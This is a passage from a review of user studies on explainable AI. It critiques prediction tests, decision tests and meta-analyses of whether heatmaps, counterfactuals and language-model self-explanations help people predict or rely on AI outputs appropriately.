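If the AI is right 90% of the time and the participant 95% of the time, a participant with no understanding of the AI has an expected score of 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. If the AI is wrong on half the test inputs, the expected score is 50% whatever the participant's accuracy *h*. Colin and colleagues therefore chose images so that the AI was wrong on half of them in the two tasks where participants were likely to know the answers.

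This remedy works fully only if people do equally well on the inputs the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose people name the animal correctly on 90% of the images the AI gets right but only 60% of those it gets wrong, because blurred or unusual photographs are hard for both. Their answers would match the AI's on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%, of the test. A score above 50% is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, and researchers still need to compare it with the score of a group given no explanations. The balanced test is also artificial because the AI fails far more often in it than most systems do in use.

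Researchers can also choose a task that participants know nothing about, or disguise a familiar one. Colin and colleagues used leaves from two plant families for one of their tasks. Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2".

### Six kinds of heatmap on three image tasks

Colin and colleagues combined these precautions in one of the larger experiments on whether heatmaps help people predict an AI. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and hidden attention checks. Each participant worked on one of three tasks:

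- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier relied on the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. The explanation should help people detect this bias.
- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families that people cannot tell apart by the leaf's overall shape. The explanation should reveal a strategy that non-experts would not find alone.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** A standard classifier trained on ImageNet often confused these two animals. The explanation should help people understand its mistakes.

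For each task, Colin and colleagues assigned about 30 people to each of eight groups. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method. One group saw no explanation, and another saw non-informative control maps, which showed what stands out to the eye in each picture regardless of the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and any maps assigned to their group. They then predicted the outputs for seven new images without maps.

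#### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues compare each group's accuracy with that of the group without explanations. If *P*(explanation) is the share of correct predictions after training with explanations, and *P*(none) the share after training on the same images without them, then for each round:

Utility = *P*(explanation) / *P*(none)

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means that people did worse with them. Colin and colleagues describe the overall score as the area under the curve formed by the rounds, and a plain average of the three ratios reproduces their published figures. For Grad-CAM, a method that produces smooth, blob-like heatmaps, the husky and wolf results were:

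| Round | With Grad-CAM | No explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |
| Average | | | 1.34 |

Grad-CAM therefore raised accuracy by about a third in relative terms, or by about 21 percentage points.

The ratio is limited because nobody can score more than 100%. If people without explanations correctly predict 60% of outputs, the highest possible Utility is 100 / 60, or 1.67. If they predict 90%, it is 1.11. In the table below, asterisks mark results significantly better than no explanation, and the bottom row gives the score for perfect predictions.

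| Condition | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Perfect predictions | 1.63 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Even perfect predictions on the leaves would have received a lower utility score than Grad-CAM did on huskies and wolves. Utility scores can rank methods within a task, but comparing them across tasks is misleading unless the groups without explanations predicted about equally well.

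#### Why heatmaps helped with wolves and not with foxes

Heatmaps helped on two of the three tasks, leaves and huskies versus wolves. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant gain on both. Saliency tied for the best score of the six methods on leaves but tied for the worst on huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps suit fine features such as leaf veins but make broad features such as a snowy background hard to recognise. No method helped on the foxes, although people without explanations predicted only about 60% of outputs correctly, which left room for improvement.

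Colin and colleagues examined three properties of the heatmaps, including faithfulness and visual complexity, to find out why the maps failed on the fox task. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels each map marked as most important and recording how far the classifier's score fell. The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful than the others. Across the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the more faithful methods tended, if anything, to be less useful. Visual complexity did not explain the failure either.

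The third property was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A heatmap shows which part of the image the classifier relied on, but not what about that part mattered. The location is enough for the wolf classifier, because people who see that the background matters can also see that it is snow in one picture and grass in another. But if a map highlights the ears of both a kit fox and a red fox, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their size, shape or colour. The more alike the highlighted regions were on a computed measure of visual similarity, the less the heatmaps helped. The foxes' regions were very similar for every method.

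This account is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only three tasks, which also differed in their classifiers and in how often the classifiers were wrong. The classifier often confused the two foxes, and its mistakes may follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 training images. Participants spent only five to eight minutes on the whole experiment, so the result is weak evidence of what people might learn from heatmaps over weeks of use.

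#### A repeat with visual concepts

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reused the protocol in *VisionLogic* to test explanations based on concepts, which are recurring visual patterns such as a beak or the tip of an ear. They recruited 531 people, of whom 465 passed the screening. The leaf images were no longer available, so they used otters and beavers instead. Their method, also called VisionLogic, scored 1.25 on huskies and wolves, 1.10 on otters and beavers, and 0.98 on the foxes.

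For otters and beavers, the highest possible score was only 1.13, because people without explanations already predicted between 84% and 92% of the outputs. VisionLogic cut errors by a larger proportion on this task (from about 11% to 2%) than on huskies and wolves (from 32% to 15%). However, with only 18 people in the VisionLogic group, Geng and colleagues report a significant advantage over two older concept methods but not over giving no explanation.

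Again, no explanation method helped participants predict the classifier's outputs for the fox images. Geng and colleagues showed all the concepts as boxes drawn on the image, which, like heatmaps, mainly show people where to look. Participants may also have been able to succeed in this test by recognising the animals. Without explanations, they predicted 84% to 89% of the outputs correctly, compared with about 60% in Colin and colleagues' version. Such high scores are hard to reconcile with a classifier that is wrong half the time.

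### Predicting a price

Many AI systems output a number instead of a label, so a participant's prediction can be close without matching exactly. Researchers then measure how far the prediction is from the AI's output.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* with an AI that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. They divided 236 online participants into four groups. One group received no explanation, one received importance scores, and two received counterfactual explanations of what would lower the AI's price by 50,000. Of these two, one received point counterfactuals, which give a single value for each feature, such as a living area of 95 square metres, and the other received interval counterfactuals, which give a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

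The experiment had three stages:

1. In 20 trials, participants saw a house, the AI's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. In 20 more trials, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the AI's price. Afterwards they learned both figures and saw the explanation.
3. In 30 final trials, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves.

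In the first stage, of the three groups given explanations, only the group with interval counterfactuals estimated the true price significantly better than people with no explanation. In the second stage, no group was significantly better than another at estimating the AI's price. Röber and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people interpret individual outputs without enabling them to reproduce the AI's behaviour.

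They also describe the first result as better model understanding, which is harder to accept. The AI's price was on the screen, so participants could improve their estimates by staying closer to it, without knowing how the AI calculated it. The third stage gives this reading some support, because when all the features were visible, the interval group handed the decision to the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. Only the second stage tested whether people could predict the AI. Its result does not rule out a small benefit, particularly because all four groups could learn from the AI's prices in the feedback.

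Another reason interval counterfactuals might not help in the second stage is that each range describes how the AI would treat variations on one house. To price a different house, participants need a rule that holds across houses, which they would have to piece together from many separate ranges.

### Predicting a chess program stronger than any person

People have their own idea of the right answer for photographs and house prices. In chess, the best programs play better than any human, so even leading experts may not be able to say what makes a move good. Their annotations of the evidence for a move would then include only what people already know. Researchers can still check people's predictions against the move the program chooses.

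Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach top players ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on and use to solve a task. They represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations and searched for the simplest direction that accounted for a planned sequence of moves.

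Schut and colleagues then used two filters to remove most of the unsuitable candidates. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. It also had to be teachable, which they checked by testing whether another AI system with no prior knowledge of the concept could learn and use it.

The players received no verbal description of the concepts. They had to work out the general idea behind each one by studying chess positions that illustrated it, together with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the right-hand side of the board. AlphaZero instead makes a quiet queen move that prepares to regroup its pieces on the other side.

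Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, took part. After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four picked the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. This form of forward simulation is hard because a position offers dozens of legal moves instead of two labels, and the players' long experience often pointed to a different move.

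The result shows that people can learn to predict an AI on a task where nobody could have annotated the evidence. However, Schut and colleagues compared the later results of four exceptional players with their own earlier ones, so practice or easier positions may have contributed. AlphaZero's strength also makes it unclear what the test measures, because a grandmaster who finds its move may have learned how AlphaZero plays or may have just found the best move. Researchers cannot build a balanced test by choosing positions where the program is usually wrong.

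### Language models' explanations of themselves

People can read a language model's explanation of its own answer and then try to predict its answers to related questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A user asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it answers "yes" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect it to answer "yes" for starfish too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though the new answer is correct.

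In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), participants judged what answer a model's explanation implied for each new question. They had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own knowledge only to fill the gaps. This setup tests whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. To find out whether the explanation improves people's predictions, researchers also need to measure how well people predict without it.

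Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made that comparison with 28 student volunteers and explanations from GPT-4, by now an old model. Each participant saw a yes-or-no question, the answer from a "robot" and a follow-up question, and had to predict the robot's next answer rather than give their own. In the second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation. Hong and Roth produced the follow-up questions in seven ways, with these results:

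| How the follow-up was produced | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing an assumption in the question | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Replacing a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
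| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall accuracy was two percentage points higher with the explanations, roughly 15 extra correct predictions in 700. That difference could easily be due to chance, or to practice, since the phase with explanations came second. But participants became much more confident in their predictions, with their average rating rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

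The choice of follow-up questions affected people's accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without any explanation, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the type of follow-up. If a follow-up nearly paraphrases the original question, people can predict correctly by expecting the same answer, but this fails when the follow-up reverses a condition the answer depends on. A researcher could therefore make a model look predictable or unpredictable by choosing the questions, which is a good reason to report results for each type separately.

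Participants' written reasons show how the explanations helped and misled them. Participants tended to predict correctly when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, and had more trouble when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation did not mention. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred from this that the robot would judge police officers' work dangerous.

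Self-explanations also raise the problem of prior knowledge again, because they can teach people the facts they need to answer the follow-up question themselves. If the model answers correctly, people's predictions will then often match its answer even if they have learned nothing about the model. Hong and Roth (2026) found signs of this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using a language model instead of people to make the predictions. One model's step-by-step reasoning also improved predictions of other models' answers, though less than predictions of that model's own answers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the task. Experiments with people could check for this by giving some participants an explanation written by a different model.

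### When the output is free text

Researchers can score a prediction of a yes-or-no answer by checking whether it matches the model's output. But even someone who understood the model perfectly could not predict the exact words of a summary or a piece of advice, so for these outputs researchers have to decide which differences between the prediction and the output matter.

Limpijankit and colleagues treat a prediction as a set of possible outputs. Suppose the explanation for a model's summary of a news article is that it includes the key event. A reader given an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics can then rule out any summary that omits the ceremony, though many wordings remain possible. The explanation succeeds if it narrows the possibilities and the actual summary is among those left.

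Nobody can list all the acceptable summaries, so Limpijankit and colleagues check the explanation piece by piece. GPT-4 Turbo produces an output and an explanation, splits the explanation into small units of information, and writes new inputs to which it should apply. Human annotators check that every unit applies to the new input. They then count how many units appear in the model's new output:

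precision = units of the explanation found in the new output / all units of the explanation

If an explanation mentions the key event, the date and a quotation, and the new summary includes the event and the date but no quotation, precision is 2/3.

For news summaries, average precision was 0.81 when the model reasoned before answering and 0.89 when it explained itself afterwards. For answers to medical questions, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model the original explanation and had it write new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores were low because the model did not act as its explanations implied.

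The medical figures are, however, less reliable than those for news. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. The original explanation still applied to only 52 of the 90 medical questions it wrote, compared with 74 of the 76 news articles. Even checking whether a unit appears in a text requires judgement. On the news summaries, Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.35 to 0.71.

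This solution to the scoring problem also changes what the experiment measures. The annotators compare a list with a finished text and never predict anything. This shows whether the model's behaviour is consistent with its explanation, but not whether a reader would have anticipated that behaviour. The experiment also has no comparison without explanations. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, as readers would expect, so an explanation stating that the summary will include it can have high precision without giving readers any new information about the model.

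## Testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation

A doctor using a diagnostic AI can see its output and has to decide whether to accept it rather than predict it. In a decision test, people see the explanation while they do the real task or judge whether the AI is right, and researchers count their correct decisions. Leakage is not a concern here, because participants are supposed to know the AI's answer.

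To measure what the explanation adds, researchers compare people who see the AI's answer and the explanation with people who see only the answer. A comparison with people who have no AI would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the answer.

### Why decision tests need task labels

In a prediction test, the correct answer for the husky on snow is "wolf", because that is the classifier's output. In a decision test the correct answer is "husky", so the participant has to overrule the classifier. Researchers therefore need a task label for every test case in a decision test, which means someone has to know that the animal is a husky. They still don't need evidence annotations marking the part of the photograph that shows it.

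Decision tests are possible for some tasks where explanations cannot be checked against annotations. Researchers know which texts a machine wrote if they generated the texts themselves, even though nobody can mark the evidence in them. Hate speech is harder to test because people disagree about the label as well as the evidence. If two annotators call a post hateful and a third calls it merely offensive, a participant who rejects the AI's answer of "hateful" may have made a mistake or may agree with the third annotator, and an accuracy score cannot distinguish these cases.

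### How an average hides over-reliance

People can go wrong with an AI's advice in two ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A single accuracy figure mixes them. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the cases, and people are right on a share *r* of those cases and a share *w* of the others, then:

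overall accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on 70 of them:

| | AI's answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right (70 cases) | 56 (80%) | 63 (90%) |
| Correct when the AI is wrong (30 cases) | 15 (50%) | 8 (27%) |
| Correct overall | 71 | 71 |

The explanation made people accept the AI's answer more often whether or not it was right, and the number of wrong answers they accepted rose from 15 to 22. The bottom row is the same with and without the explanation only because, at this AI's accuracy, the extra right answers people accepted offset the extra wrong ones. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as here but the AI were right half the time, the explanation would lower their overall accuracy from 65% to 58%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the explanation would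 raise their accuracy from 77% to 84%. Researchers often set the AI's accuracy themselves by choosing the test cases, and that choice can determine whether an explanation appears to help.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and some also read an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people followed the AI more often when they read explanations, whether it was right or wrong.

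When a question has more than two possible answers, people can reject the AI's wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time on questions it had got wrong. When they rejected it, they found the correct answer only 29% of the time. Researchers therefore need to report how often people accept wrong answers separately from how often they replace them with right ones.

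### Two tasks for visual explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers in 19 studies with 50 online participants each, 950 people in all. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet matches parts of a photograph to small patches of training images, and ProtoTree arranges such matches as a series of yes-or-no steps. Most studies used photographs of birds, whose species few lay people can identify.

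In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. The results for birds were:

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct choice of four, AI right | Correct choice of four, AI wrong |
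|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

Across the bird studies and a second set with everyday objects, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. They picked the correct prediction out of four about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

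The agreement task measures how readily people believe a prediction that comes with an explanation. Someone who believed everything would accept wrong predictions as often as right ones, so the useful figure is the gap between the two columns, which is only 5 percentage points for Grad-CAM and 20 for ProtoPNet. A general willingness to believe doesn't help in the distinction task, because participants have to compare four options, exactly one of which is correct.

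Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes in both tasks. If the names were visible, anyone shown a photograph of a cat and the options "cat", "lorry", "teapot" and "violin" could choose correctly without looking at a heatmap. Hiding the names forces people to use the explanations, but it also rules out a comparison group that sees no explanations, because that group would have nothing to base a choice on. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the scores with chance.

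This weakens their interpretation of the agreement results. They attribute participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust. But participants might have believed just as many wrong predictions without an explanation, since people often assume that a computer is right. The results are stronger evidence that the explanations failed to expose errors than that the explanations created the trust.

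The 40% average also hides variation. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the AI was right but were close to guessing when it was wrong. One possible reason is how the researchers coloured the maps. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, they scaled the four heatmaps for each photograph together, so some looked stronger than others. BagNet is designed to output the class with the strongest heatmap, so a participant who picks the strongest map is copying the AI's answer, including its mistakes.

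Colin and colleagues object that Kim and colleagues simplified the more complicated explanations, which makes the comparison between methods unfair. ProtoTree's tree has 511 decision points and up to ten steps per prediction, but participants worked through only the last two steps because the whole sequence had overwhelmed people in Kim and colleagues' pilot studies. The simplification probably helped ProtoTree's score, which was still the lowest on correct predictions.

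*HIVE* also provides evidence on whether explanations that match human annotations help people decide. Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how much the Grad-CAM heatmap overlapped the annotated object, in line with earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues. The overlap scores could hardly have helped, because the heatmap for a wrong class can hit the object almost as often as the heatmap for the right one. On everyday photographs that the AI classified correctly, the hit rate in the pointing game was 95% for the right class and 93% for the runner-up.

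### The same plates of food, for prediction and for decision

Researchers often hope that results from prediction tests will carry over to the real task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked this by using the same 24 photographs of food for a prediction test and the real task. The question was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and gave either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had detected as its explanation.

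In the prediction experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 other people made the decisions themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by participants, prediction experiment | 62% | 38% |
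| Preferred by participants, decision experiment | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

Participants' preferences reversed between the experiments. The prediction scores also did not indicate that one kind of explanation would help people catch far more errors than the other. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could tell from the similar plates that it had identified the wrong dish. Overall decision accuracy would not have revealed the difference either, because the rates in the table average about 74% and 73% when the AI is right 75% of the time.

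Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's decision takes more effort than making a decision with its help, because people have to study the explanation to make a prediction but can skip it and accept the recommendation when making a decision. Participants in the prediction experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, which may be why they preferred the photographs. In the decision experiment, people may have avoided the effort by trusting the AI that gave the lists.

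The experiment is stronger evidence about preferences than about prediction scores. In the prediction experiment, participants saw the plate's true fat content. Anyone who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer would have matched the AI about 75% of the time, but participants matched it only 64% of the time. Because they scored below this simple strategy, the test may be too crude to detect a difference in understanding. Equal scores don't establish that people understood the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation.

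Buçinca and colleagues also report that explanations raised the accuracy of decisions from 68% with the AI's recommendation alone to 74%. Only 19 people received the recommendation without an explanation, and the published statistics appear to treat each person's 24 answers as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

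### Whether prediction is a minimum requirement

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* defends prediction tests on the grounds that being able to predict the AI is a "minimal requirement". It argues that an explanation is unlikely to improve people's decisions in practice if it can't help them predict the AI in a controlled setting where they have no other knowledge to draw on. But it concedes that the results of prediction tests don't necessarily forecast how well people and an AI will perform together.

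*HIVE* supports the claim that passing is not enough, because participants could often tell what the AI had predicted but not that it was wrong. In the heatmap studies, Kim and colleagues asked participants to pick both the class they thought the AI had predicted and the class they thought was correct. When the AI was right, both questions had the same answer, and with Grad-CAM on birds the scores were similar, at 69.2% and 71.2%. When the AI was wrong, participants identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, but identified the correct class only 26.4% of the time.

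It is less clear whether failing a prediction test rules an explanation out. With BagNet's heatmaps, participants were near chance on both questions when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if the defence is right. But in the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, interval counterfactuals improved people's own estimates without measurably improving their predictions of the AI. They may have improved the estimates only by keeping them closer to the AI's price.

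The requirement might also not hold in principle, because an explanation can help people check an answer without teaching them how the AI behaves. For example, someone who reads the AI's worked solution to an equation may spot a sign error and reject the answer without being able to predict what the AI will do with the next equation. Being able to predict the AI's behavior is a reasonable minimum for claiming that people understand it, but not for claiming that an explanation improves their decisions.

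### Checking a language model's answers

Law school entrance questions are a task where people can check a written argument in this way. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. They counted how often participants agreed with the right answers and how often they recovered from the wrong ones, which meant rejecting the AI's answer and finding the correct one:

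| Support | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's own explanations accepted more of its right answers and rejected more of its wrong ones, so their higher average didn't come with more over-reliance. They were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. People who saw only the answers rejected more than a third of the right ones, so they did worse than if they had accepted every answer.

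On visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit. Among 100 participants, those who read a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw a different AI's answers, with a probability for each option, recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. The two groups' overall accuracies were close, at about 57% and 60.5%. Written reasoning is easy to check against a written question, but a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check against the picture, which could explain why the explanations didn't help here.

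Each group in both experiments had only 20 people, and the differences in recovery on the visual puzzles narrowly missed statistical significance. For the LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one set may have been copied by mistake. The gain of 24 percentage points in overall accuracy is large for an experiment of this kind and needs to be replicated.

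#### False trust in exam answers

In the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants had some background in the subject but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and lost part of a bonus for every misjudgement. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of a person's accepted answers that are wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
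|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The group that read arguments in favour accepted 74 of every 100 right answers and 58 of every 100 wrong ones, so 58 of every 132 answers it accepted were wrong, a false-trust rate of 43.9%. This rate depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. A person who accepted everything would have a false-trust rate of 50% in this experiment but 10% with an AI that was right nine times out of ten, so rates from different studies are comparable only if the AIs were equally accurate.

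Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and arguments for the answer are persuasive without being informative and increase false trust. By their own definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Reasoning traces raised the acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left the acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who read the traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who read arguments on both sides. Only the one-sided arguments for the answer increased the acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

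People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. This matters most where accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer. However, each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily move it by 5 points or more.

Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Their accuracy in judging the AI's answers differed accordingly:

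| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might find it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Model's reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best with no explanation, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. Everyone else did better with any of the explanations than with none. The figures for people who knew the solution are the least reliable, because Palod and colleagues had recruited participants who would rarely know it. Still, pooling all three levels of familiarity could make an explanation that helps some users and distracts others appear to have almost no benefit.

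### The average gain across experiments

The LSAT result is an exception. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. It leaves out studies in which people predicted the AI's output, so it covers only decision tests. It expresses each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the spread of individual scores.

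AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, a moderate effect. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which is less than one percentage point if individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. Most of the improvement over unaided decisions therefore comes from the advice.

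Even this small gain may be overstated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after the fact. Explanations added 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

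These averages describe overall accuracy on tasks where each decision is either right or wrong. Haag did not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so a result near zero could mean that explanations changed nobody's decisions, or that they increased the acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, as in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. The studies also varied widely, so a small average doesn't rule out a large benefit on a particular task.

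### Feedback and learning

Most decision tests give people little chance to learn when an AI is reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether each decision was correct. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

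Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which compares how well a person and an AI perform together with how well the better of the two performs alone. This standard is harder to meet than Haag's. People given an explanation can make better decisions than people given only the AI's advice, yet still do worse than the AI alone if they keep overruling it when it is right.

When studies provided explanations without feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31 on a standardised scale similar to Haag's. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how much to trust the AI. For example, a participant might discover that the AI is usually wrong when its explanation mentions the background of a photograph, and start to overrule it in those cases.

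The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The estimate of 0.30 has a credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero or slightly negative. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the pattern held, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences.

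Marusich and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against a strong version of the claim. Participants learned after every decision whether it had been correct, yet they were no more accurate with the written explanations than with the prediction alone. Twenty decisions after a short practice may be too few to learn from, and a fluent justification may give no clue about when the model is wrong. A better test would randomly assign both feedback and explanations, run for longer, and compare people's later decisions separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

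Feedback in an experiment is also faster and more complete than most users get at work. Researchers can reveal the task label seconds after each decision, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, so an explanation that helps people in an experiment may not help them at work.

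## Ratings, comprehension questions and people's own accounts

Prediction and decision tests need many trials per participant, so researchers often use quicker measures. They ask people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I understand how the AI works", answer factual questions about an explanation's content, or describe the AI's rule in their own words. These measures can give conflicting results for the same person. Someone looking at the snow heatmap might rate it as perfectly clear, correctly identify the snow as the brightest region, and still write that the classifier tells wolves from huskies by their fur. The rating shows that they feel they understand, and the factual answer shows that they can read a heatmap, but only the written rule shows that they have misunderstood the classifier.

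### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a widely used set of rating statements. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five cover whether the person understands how the model works and whether the explanations are satisfactory, complete, detailed enough and useful. The other three cover whether the explanations show the person how to use the model, how accurate it is and when to trust it.

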